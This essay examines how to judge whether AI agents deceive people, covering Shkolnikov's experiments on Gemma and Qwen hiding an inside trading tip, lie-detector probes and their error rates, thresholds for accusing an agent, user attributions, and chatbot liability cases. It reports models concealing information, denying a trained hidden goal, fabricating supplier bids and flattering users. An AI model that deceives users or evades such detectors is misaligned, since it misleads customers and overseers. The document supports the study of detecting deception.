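Shkolnikov asks what would show that a misleading output came from a deceptive mechanism. A machine could complete two sentences by tossing coins. One toss determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it will say that it will trade and won't admit it. Nobody would call the machine deceitful, but a test based only on its output would count those cases as deception.

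Shkolnikov names four mistakes researchers can make when interpreting such evidence, and tests for them in two fairly small models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

Deferred commitment is the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice. In one experiment, models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run reached the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When asked afterwards what they had chosen, the models spread their answers over all ten options. If the instructions had named a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. So if an auditor asks the shop's agent the next day why it wrote "in stock", the agent may make up its answer on the spot.

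Selection misattribution means mistaking an unlucky random draw for the answer the model preferred. Because the choice among likely words is partly random, a model can favour the true answer and still produce the false one. Shkolnikov asked questions about an equipment log and examined the cases where the sampling settings left the false answer possible. About a fifth of the sampled answers were false, including some produced when the model favoured the true answer. The distinction matters for explaining the error, but an agent that misstates the stock in a fifth of its conversations will mislead many customers whichever answer it prefers.

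A model that prefers a false answer may do so for some reason other than to mislead. Assuming that it prefers the answer because it misleads is called utility misattribution. To test for this, Shkolnikov adapted an experiment in which a trading system called Alpha buys shares on an inside tip and must then answer a question about it from its manager, Amy. In some versions, Amy already knew about the tip. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is the poker player's pattern, since the answer depends on what the other person knows. But the effect depended heavily on wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was phrased positively and 8 when it was phrased negatively. For Qwen, it was 25 and 1.

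Emergence misattribution means crediting a model with a strategy that came from somewhere else. Giving Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip had much less effect than adding instructions on how to hide it, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov argues that no experiment has yet shown that a deceptive objective was the model's own, since prompts and training could always have supplied it. This standard is very hard to meet, because everything a model does comes from its prompts and training. It is also stricter than his own definition of deceit, which allows the objective to come from outside the model. If the shop's agent misleads customers because the owner told it to raise sales, it can still be deceiving them strategically.

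### Future risk and harm already done

An auditor deciding whether the agent should also negotiate with suppliers most needs to know whether its false message was strategic deception, because each explanation of the message predicts different behavior. If the agent wrote "in stock" to make the customer believe it and buy, it should stop when she already knows that the shelf is empty, and it may well mislead suppliers when that would save money. If the message was a habit, it should recur whenever a customer sounds ready to buy, whatever she knows. If the agent trusted an outdated product page, correcting the page should solve the problem. The auditor can separately vary what the customer knows, whether she sounds ready to buy, and what the page says, as Shkolnikov varied what Amy knew. Knowing only that the agent lied would help the auditor less, because it could have lied out of habit or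 for gain, and the two predict different behavior.

Rates of behavioural deception are also useful to her if the new work resembles the test. Claude Opus 5 produced no deceptive reports in 472 runs of AgentDecept. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate on similar tasks is unlikely to exceed about 3 ÷ 472, or 0.6%, if the judge's verdicts were correct. But the same model made up supplier bids in the vending simulation. AgentDecept measures what agents report to the people they work for, and a model that is honest with its user may still mislead others on the user's behalf.

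Behavioural deception is the better definition for harm already done. The customer's loss is the same whatever the agent believed, and she and the shop can both check the record, whereas a dispute over the agent's goals could go on indefinitely. The label does not settle who is to blame or show that the agent meant to cheat her.

The auditor and the customer can agree that the message misled the customer and that it may have been a mistake. They mean different things by "deceptive", but what the agent believed and intended doesn't depend on which of them is asking.

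## How the costs of error set the threshold for a verdict of deception

Suppose the auditor has tested the shop's agent and thinks it 60% likely that the agent meant to mislead the customer about the kettle. She could read more of the agent's conversations, announce publicly that it deceives people, or recommend a penalty for the shop. Whether 60% is enough for each of these actions seems to depend on how bad it would be to take that action by mistake.

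Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The classic argument that its cost affects how much evidence is enough comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
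4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question in terms of probability.

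Rudner argues that science involves values because even an unbiased scientist has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Earlier arguments for the same conclusion relied on scientists' biases and their choice of problems. The usual reply to those arguments, that a good scientist keeps bias out and that the choice of problem comes before the science starts, doesn't answer Rudner. Bruce Wavell objects that Rudner has established his conclusion only for hypotheses that people accept for medical or social purposes, not for those they accept purely to advance knowledge. Even if Wavell is right, Rudner's argument still applies to the auditor, who wants a verdict so that she can decide what to do about the agent.

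### Reporting only the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. He imagines a physician deciding whether to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a pet monkey. Both want to know whether a batch of vaccine is free of active virus, and the evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore fail one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both doesn't help, because it gives the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should either give them both the probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each. A scientific law raises the same problem on a larger scale, because people will rely on it in many different decisions.

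Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that reporting a hypothesis as 60% probable means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is 60%, and that accepting hypotheses involves values. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. Someone can, for instance, be 60% confident of rain without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. But Jeffrey considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he allowed that the difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his picture looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probability to them.

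Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics that Rudner's argument fails as it stands, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She strengthens his reply by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. That difference might matter because an auditor can be 60% confident without deciding anything, but publishing "60%" is an action, and she has to decide how much checking to do first.

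### Choices made before the verdict

The philosopher Heather Douglas extends the argument to earlier stages of a study. Her main example, which the reading notes *Douglas on choices and values in science* summarise, is a study of rats given dioxin for two years. Over 14 years, three groups examined slides of the rats' livers and got different results because they had different standards for what counts as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard gives fewer false positives but misses more real cancers, which makes dioxin look safer. Anyone who uses the counts to calculate a probability of cancer relies on that choice of standard, even if they never accept or reject a hypothesis.

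Researchers who study deception in AI systems make similar choices. Asad and colleagues, for example, count doubtful responses as not deceptive, which protects models from false accusations and lowers the measured rate of deception. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had a judge model rate its confidence that another model had lied from 0 to 10, and counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie, a cutoff they chose by rule of thumb. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes on answers to politically sensitive questions, keeping only those that a judge scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for falsehood. Dropping the answers in between makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the answers that are hardest for a detector to classify.

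Some writers on risk assessment think that choices like these should aim only at accuracy, and that values should be considered openly at the end, when somebody decides what to do. That rule works well when one option is clearly more accurate. It gives less guidance on where to set a cut-off such as 8 out of 10, because moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

### The threshold

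Jeffrey's rule for rational choice is to pick the act with the higher expected value, and a threshold for acting on a verdict follows from it. Let *p* be the probability that the agent deceived the customer. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning that the auditor acts as if the agent were deceptive when it wasn't. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning that she fails to act when it was. Both costs are relative to what the right decision would have cost in the same situation. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*, so she should act when

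(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), so she should act when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, it is 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose these three ratios apply, in order, to reading more conversations, accusing the agent publicly and penalising the shop. The auditor's 60% would then justify the first two but not the penalty.

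*M* should include only harm that acting would prevent. If reading more conversations would uncover the deception only half the time, *M* is at most half the harm the deception does, and the threshold rises.

### What a flag means when deception is rare

The figures in this example are invented. A company has 100,000 transcripts of its agent's conversations, and the agent deceived someone in 100 of them. A detector catches 95% of the deceptive transcripts and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 deceptive transcripts and 999 honest ones, and the chance that a flagged transcript is deceptive is

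95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%.

More than nine in ten flags are wrong, although the detector wrongly flags only one honest transcript in a hundred. These two error rates are easy to confuse. Rudner, for example, describes using a 5% significance level as being wrong once in every twenty times, but that is the error rate only among cases where there is no effect to find.

A flagged transcript has an 8.7% chance of being deceptive, which is above the 1% needed to justify a closer look if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A transcript picked at random, at 0.1%, and an unflagged one, at about 0.005%, both fall below that threshold. The detector lets reviewers find 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts by reading 1,094 instead of 100,000. But 8.7% is far below the 50% needed for a public accusation if the two errors are equally bad, or the 91% needed for a punishment if a false alarm is ten times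 as bad as a miss. With the same catch rate, the detector could raise at most 95 false alarms to reach 50%, a rate of just under 0.1%, and at most nine to reach 91%.

The company could also have human reviewers check the flagged transcripts. Suppose they confirm 90% of the true flags and wrongly confirm 2% of the false ones. They would confirm about 86 deceptive transcripts and 20 honest ones, so a confirmed flag would be right about 81% of the time. That would be enough for the accusation but not the punishment. The calculation assumes that whatever misled the detector doesn't also mislead the reviewers. If most of the false alarms came from convincing role-play, the reviewers might wrongly confirm far more than 2% of them.

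### How often current detectors are wrong

Hollinsworth and colleagues report the most encouraging recent results. They trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it believed to be false, regardless of intent. For one test, they trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny having this goal. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of honest ones.

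When the model's instructions said that the user was on the free tier, it behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may have "believed" it had no hidden goal here, in which case the denials were sincere and the probe was right not to flag them. They may be right, but it is hard to score a detector when nobody can independently check what the model believed.

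Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, re-examined a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported as catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. The released code had mistakenly set the alarm threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of the average score for each response. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the catch rate fell to 73.2% on one of the test sets.

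The researchers also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and deny them, and scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Two existing detectors that had scored 0.85 on models prompted to lie scored 0.52 and 0.50 on these models, and a new probe scored 0.65. A judge that could read the models' written reasoning did best, with 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

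Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can differ in how often their flags are right. One could score 0.65 by catching 31% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate, and another by catching 65% with a 35% false alarm rate. In the invented collection of transcripts, a flag from the first detector would be right 3% of the time, and a flag from the second about 0.2%.

At its strictest threshold, the falsification probe that Zhang and colleagues trained for AgentDecept caught 19% of deceptive runs. It caught 57% when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and all of them when it allowed false alarms on 5%. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn but catches per run, and a run averages 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than 2% or 5%. The results are also based on only 37 deceptive runs.

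The table below shows the results each detector would produce on the invented 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive, if its measured rates held. For the AgentDecept probe, the table uses the per-turn rate as a per-transcript rate.

| Detector | Caught | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right | Deceptive transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 8.7% | 5 |
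| Hidden-goal denials (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 94% | 2–3% | 3.0–4.5% | 6 |
| Earlier probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73% | 1% | 6.8% | 27 |
| AgentDecept falsification, stricter threshold (Zhang and colleagues) | 19% | 1% | 1.9% | 81 |
| AgentDecept falsification, looser threshold (Zhang and colleagues) | 57% | 2% | 2.8% | 43 |

Every detector in the table would, at the 1% threshold, justify a closer look, but none comes near justifying an accusation. A better catch rate wouldn't help much, because it can't exceed 100%. Reducing false alarms would help more, as would using the detector where deception is more common. If 10,000 of the transcripts were deceptive, a flag from the invented detector would be right 91% of the time.

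### Errors in the labels

All the measured rates depend on the researchers having labelled the test cases correctly. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset of multiple-choice answers that models had given under pressure, using a model trained to be helpful without refusing. Its answers differed from the answer key in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. The checking model may itself have been wrong, and they don't know how much the disagreements affect published results. But if every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66% of lies and to raise false alarms on 13% of honest answers. A detector that had learned the labelling mistakes would score better than the perfect one.

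Even small labelling errors matter for serious accusations. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate, based on another AI model's verdicts, that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset are wrong. If 0.74% of the cases labelled honest in a test set were actually deceptive, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.74%. The test therefore couldn't confirm the rate of under 0.1% that a serious accusation requires. Even with perfect labels, the auditor would need to test about 3,200 honest transcripts with no false alarms to be reasonably confident of a rate that low.

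A single rate can also hide differences between kinds of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a detector might recognise strategic deception perfectly and still miss misleading habits, since the two may have little in common inside the model. The detector's overall score would then depend on how many examples of each the test contained.

### Who pays for each mistake

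The costs of a false alarm and a miss usually fall on different people.

| | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or shop owner | Loses sales and reputation, and may have to withdraw a good product | May face claims later, if anyone discovers the deception |
| Users | Lose a useful service or waste time checking it | Lose money or act on false information |
| Competitors | May gain the accused company's customers | Lose sales to a company whose agent lies |
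| The public | Waits longer for useful products and learns to ignore warnings | Remains exposed to a system that may do worse |

Whoever sets the threshold may count only some of these costs. Suppose a false alarm costs the developer 10 and everyone else 2, while a miss costs the developer 1 and everyone else 50. If the developer counts only its own costs, its threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 91%. If it counts everyone's costs, the threshold is 12 ÷ (12 + 51), or about 19%. At the auditor's estimate of 60%, a developer counting only its own costs would leave the agent running, although stopping it would be better overall. A competitor that gained from a false accusation might have a negative *F*, and would then want to publish the accusation however weak the evidence was.

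Adding up the costs also requires a value judgement. A million customers who each lose $3.50 lose more in total than an engineer who loses her job over a false accusation, but it isn't obvious that their loss is worse.

### Whether the costs change what the agent did

Rudner's argument is about when to accept a hypothesis, not about what makes it true. A drug doesn't become more toxic because more people are about to take it. To test whether deception is different, we can change the costs and keep everything else the same. Suppose the shop buys insurance against wrongful accusations, so that a false alarm now costs it very little. The auditor's threshold for making an accusation may fall from 70% to 40%, so if she thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent was being deceptive, she should now accuse it. But the insurance can't have changed what the agent was trying to do when it sent its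 message last week.

Later discoveries support the same conclusion. If the auditor accuses the agent when she thinks deception is 60% likely, and then finds that it had copied "in stock" from an outdated product page, she should say that her accusation was reasonable but wrong. She couldn't say this if "the agent deceived the customer" were true whenever the probability of deception exceeded her threshold. According to pragmatic encroachment, whether someone knows something can depend on the stakes, but accepting this wouldn't commit anyone to the same claim about what an agent believed or intended.

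The costs of error can legitimately affect where people draw the line in borderline cases. Behavioural deception requires a message to be materially misleading, and two auditors who know all the facts might disagree about whether "only a few left" meets that standard when the shop has thirty kettles. An auditor who worries more about missing deception could reasonably use a broader definition, much as one group reading the liver slides might count more lesions as cancerous. She would count more messages as deceptive, but the messages and the agent's reasons for sending them would be the same. The two auditors could settle their disagreement by publishing their definitions.

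The argument from inductive risk therefore supports different standards of evidence for auditors, users and courts, but it doesn't show that what the agent believed or intended depends on who is asking.

### Publishing probabilities, verdicts or both

Jeffrey's example of the physician and the vet is a good argument for publishing probabilities. An auditor's report may reach a customer deciding whether to ring the shop, an owner deciding whether to replace the agent and a regulator deciding on a fine. A bare verdict of "deceptive" applies one threshold to all three decisions, and if the report doesn't state that threshold, none of these readers can tell whether it suits their decision.

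But a single probability can mislead too, because it depends on how common deception is. The 8.7% in the invented example assumes that 100 of the 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, a number the company would rarely know. If 10 were deceptive, a flag would be right 0.9% of the time, which is below the 1% threshold for a closer look. If 1,000 were, it would be right 49% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know which of these numbers is closest should publish the whole range, along with the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so that a company with a different mix of conversations can do its own calculation. Rudner's rejoinder has some force here, because the auditor must decide how much effort to spend on narrowing the range, and that depends on how much an error would matter.

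According to Cooney and colleagues, a safety argument might need to claim, for example, that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. This claim combines a probability with a verdict, since somebody has to decide that 5% is low enough. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support such claims with high confidence, though the detectors may still help as one of several auditing tools.

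Some decisions also need a verdict, because a customer won't calculate a threshold before ordering a kettle, and an agent either stays online or doesn't. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements. That is a reason to publish both the probability and the verdict, and to state which action the verdict is for and how bad each error is assumed to be. The auditor might write that the agent probably misled the customer on purpose (about 60%). She could add that this justifies checking its other conversations, because missing a deception would be far worse than making an unnecessary check, but does not justify a fine if fining an innocent shop would be ten times as bad as letting a guilty one off. A reader who thinks those two errors are equally bad would set the threshold for the fine at 50%, and could disagree with her about the fine without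 disputing her evidence.

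## What ordinary users may attribute to an AI product

An auditor can publish her error rates and how serious she assumed each kind of error to be, but a customer buying a kettle usually has only the chat window to go on. The customer reads "Yes, it's in stock", assumes the agent knows this, and orders. Several experiments have examined how readily people say that AI systems know things, and a few also tested whether people act on it.

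### What people say about chatbots and robots

People credit chatbots with knowledge much more readily than with feelings. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 in which 410 adults in the United States rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for ten states associated with intelligence, such as knowing and reasoning, and 12 for ten associated with experience, such as fear and happiness. On a separate question about conscious experience, the average was 22, and 43% chose the lowest score.

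People seem to treat belief differently from knowledge. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings on a seven-point scale and groups the capacities statistically by how people rated them. "Knowing things" fell into a group with computing and remembering, while "holding beliefs" fell into a group with free will and self-awareness. In August 2025, five capacities from the first group averaged 5.2 and five from the second averaged 2.2. Knowing something ordinarily requires believing it, so these people were probably using "know" in a weaker sense, as when someone says that a satnav knows the way.

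People are willing to say that a robot lied. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 people a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest she isn't in the hotel. When his answer was false, 92% said he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, because the manager had just gone out, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. People also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

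Kneer's story states what Ken thinks, so it shows only that people will call a robot a liar once they accept that it believes something different from what it says. The customer has to work out what the shop's agent believes. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Kneer cites work in which people interpreted robots much as they interpreted humans but would not say outright that the robots had minds. However, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) studied how people attribute guilty states of mind to AI systems, and Kneer reports that most people refused to downgrade an AI system's knowledge to "knowledge" in scare quotes.

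### What people rely on

Colombatto and colleagues also had people answer 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, people saw one labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. When the two answers differed, people switched 58% of the time. The advice came from earlier participants, not ChatGPT, and was right only 62% of the time, so taking it didn't make people noticeably more accurate.

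People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice. People who rated its intelligence highly did take more of its advice. However, people who happened to receive better advice didn't rate its intelligence any higher.

Chen and colleagues tried to change what people attribute to language models by showing them a short video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. A control group saw no video. In a first study of 470 people, those who saw the companion video rated the models higher than everyone else did on both cognitive capacities (5.0 against 4.5) and emotional ones (2.2 against 1.6). In a second study, 604 people answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The companion video again raised the ratings, but people agreed with Theta between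 74% and 77% of the time whichever video they had seen.

This makes it less likely that rating a system as intelligent causes people to follow its advice. People who already find chatbots useful may be more likely both to rate them as intelligent and to follow their advice. Alternatively, the companion video may have had two effects that cancelled out, because in the population task people who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT took slightly less of its advice.

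People did rely less on Theta when it contradicted itself. One answer, for example, contained both the claim that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that diving there was banned. People agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. Those who had seen the machine video were the most careful, agreeing with 57% of the inconsistent answers. But people agreed with wrong answers at least as often as with right ones, which is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer unaided. Little was at stake in either task, so people may behave differently when they ask about a medicine or a debt.

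### A standard for users

An ordinary user can treat an AI system as believing what it says, without a theory of machine minds, if doing so lets her predict what else it will say and how reliable it is. As long as the shop's agent sticks to its answer about the kettle and is usually right about stock, the customer may reasonably say that it thinks the kettle is in stock.

The user can check for consistency by asking again, but to judge reliability she needs a track record, either her own or a published one. The Theta experiment suggests that people are much better at noticing inconsistency than error. An agent that relies on an outdated product page will give the same wrong answer each time. Her attribution can meet the standard and still be false, so she should withdraw it if the auditor shows her evidence against it.

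### Agreement, memory and other conversations

The standard fails when a system flatters users and agrees with them too much. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model do this. Such a system can be consistent within a conversation because it keeps saying what the user seems to want to hear.

Some invented figures show how much damage this can do. Suppose half the items that customers ask about are in stock. When a customer asks neutrally, the agent says yes for 95% of the items in stock and 5% of the others, so a yes is right 95% of the time. Suppose that when she writes "I'm sure you still have this one", it says yes for 99% of the items in stock and 80% of the others. The chance that a yes is right is now

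0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%.

Because of how she asked, the answer is almost useless, though it reads the same. She can partly protect herself by asking neutrally, or by asking again as if she expected the opposite answer.

Treating the agent as believing what it says also fails when it gives a different answer in another conversation. A customer who is told on Monday that she has 60 days to get a refund will naturally tell a friend that the agent knows the refund policy. If the agent tells the friend 14 days on Tuesday, the belief the customer attributed to it predicted its answers only for the rest of Monday's conversation. Neither of them could have discovered the inconsistency from her own chat.

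People expect more continuity because human conversation works that way. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, describe the common ground of a conversation, the information that speakers presume they share. When one person asserts something and the other accepts it, both add it to the common ground and rely on it afterwards. "We should go there" makes sense only if they have already settled where "there" is. But a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long conversation may exceed that limit. Sterken and Kirkpatrick also see a conflict between keeping a conversation coherent and keeping different contexts apart. An agent that remembers a customer's old orders can pick up where she left off, but may also assume she is still buying for the hotel where she used to work.

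Users may also overestimate how much a chatbot has understood. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* reports an egocentric bias in an experiment on sarcasm. Participants received background information suggesting that a student's remark to a chatbot was either sincere or sarcastic, and were then tested on whether they expected the chatbot to detect the meaning. A customer who knows what she meant can easily forget that the chatbot has only her words to go on.

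### How design invites attributions

Companies choose much of what makes a chatbot seem to have a mind. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls systems "anthropomimetic" when their design reliably leads users to treat them as humanlike. He points to first-person pronouns, emotive language and features for building relationships. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts also blame users' emotional bonds with chatbots on long conversations and the chatbots' memory for personal details.

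Suppose the shop's agent writes to a customer, "I remember you like cordless kettles, and I'd hate you to miss this one." The word "I" suggests a single speaker who will still be there tomorrow, "I remember" suggests that she and the agent share a past, and "I'd hate" suggests that the agent cares what happens to her. The message gives her several reasons to trust the agent but no evidence about how many kettles are left.

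Shevlin describes a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. They seemed to respond less to statements of empathy than to behaviour that adapted to them, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question.

People object when they find that a machine has misrepresented itself. Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* describes a survey of 498 people about three deceptive robots. People were fairly tolerant of a robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's that her late husband would soon be home, because the lie spared her pain. They disapproved of a robot that concealed its camera and one that pretended to be in pain to avoid work. A chatbot that claims to have missed a user resembles the robot that faked pain, although the company may have designed it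 to say this.

### Whether users are mistaken

*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) argues that a user who says ChatGPT lied to her is wrong. On this view, ChatGPT has no access to the world beyond its data, so it can't judge anything to be true or false and therefore can't lie. For ChatGPT, "true" could at most mean whatever occurs most often in that data. It can still mislead people, but not intentionally.

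The argument looks weaker for an agent with an inventory tool, which connects the agent to the shelf at least indirectly. Shevlin also rejects the common argument that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Scientists can describe human vision in terms of purposes, algorithms or nerve cells, and none of these descriptions makes the others redundant. Likewise, describing a model's calculations doesn't by itself rule out describing its beliefs.

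He is more sceptical of what models say about themselves. Models learn from text by people who often mention their feelings, so we would expect models to mention feelings whether or not they had any. The Claude model that ran Anthropic's vending machine once offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body.

When users say that a chatbot "believes" something, this may be harmless shorthand, since people often attribute mental states without meaning it literally, as when a reader says that a character in a novel is jealous. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend treating chatbots as playing a role, which lets people use words like "believes" to predict what chatbots will do without mistaking them for people. In the experiments on reliance, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT didn't follow its advice more often, which offers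 some support for the view that the shorthand is harmless.

Shevlin has two objections to treating chatbots as mere role-players. First, novels aren't written to make readers fall in love with them, but some companion chatbots are designed to wear down the detachment that readers keep from fiction. Second, an actor can play a convincing character because the actor has a mind, so comparing a chatbot to an actor doesn't explain why its performance is so coherent. He suggests that language models might have beliefs and desires to a limited degree, in which case some of what users say about chatbots would be literally true.

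Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes three attitudes that people may have when they say a chatbot is conscious: pretence, ordinary belief and delusion. He thinks that some of these attributions are harmless, but that many people deserve blame for making them.

Whether the shorthand is harmless seems to depend on what the user infers from it. "It thinks the kettle's in stock" is harmless if she concludes that the agent will take her order and that asking it to check again might help. "It's sorry about last time" is riskier, because she may conclude that it will be more careful from now on. Unlike a person's apology, which is some evidence of future care, the agent's may show only that it has learned to apologise.

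### What a reasonable consumer would understand

Regulators and courts can mostly apply consumer law without deciding whether the user is mistaken about the machine. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. EU law on unfair commercial practices similarly refers to the average consumer.

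These rules protect people's choices, and a false impression can mislead someone whether it came from a lie, a mistake or chance. The company is also in the best position to prevent false impressions, because it chooses the product's name, voice and instructions and can test the product before release. If liability depended on what the product believed, a shop could defend itself by showing that its AI agent had misread the inventory and believed what it told the customer.

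The reasonable-consumer standard also protects companies, since one customer's unusual reading of a phrase like "I'd love to help" doesn't make a shop liable. When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as teenagers, the Commission considers what a reasonable member of that group would understand. Surveys like those above could then be relevant evidence of what people take a chatbot to convey, even if those people are wrong about its mind.

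A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case about negligent misrepresentation. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused his request.

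Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site more accurate than another. The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It didn't need to decide whether the chatbot believed what it wrote. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

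Regulators have also focused on what companies convey to users. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. In September 2025, the Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess the risks companion chatbots pose to children, but it didn't accuse them of wrongdoing. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further by requiring operators of companion chatbots to tell users clearly that they aren't talking to a human if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were.

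### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), she said the chatbot had misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist.

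One obstacle was that American courts have traditionally not treated information as a product. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, traces how judges have begun to separate a system's design from its content. In an earlier case against Snap, an appeals court distinguished users' messages from design features such as a filter that displayed their speed. In May 2025, the court in *Garcia* allowed product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Gervais and Nay describe some of the court's remarks about the app's humanlike design as findings, but the court had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true.

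American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it makes a product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. A chatbot that claims to be a psychotherapist could fail either test whether or not it believes the claim.

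Garcia settled before any jury decided whether Character.AI was defective, so the May 2025 ruling shows only what a plaintiff may argue. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that she settled in January 2026 with the company, its two founders and Google. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* lists *Garcia* and four related suits as settled in principle on confidential terms, while other suits continue.

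### The safety people are entitled to expect

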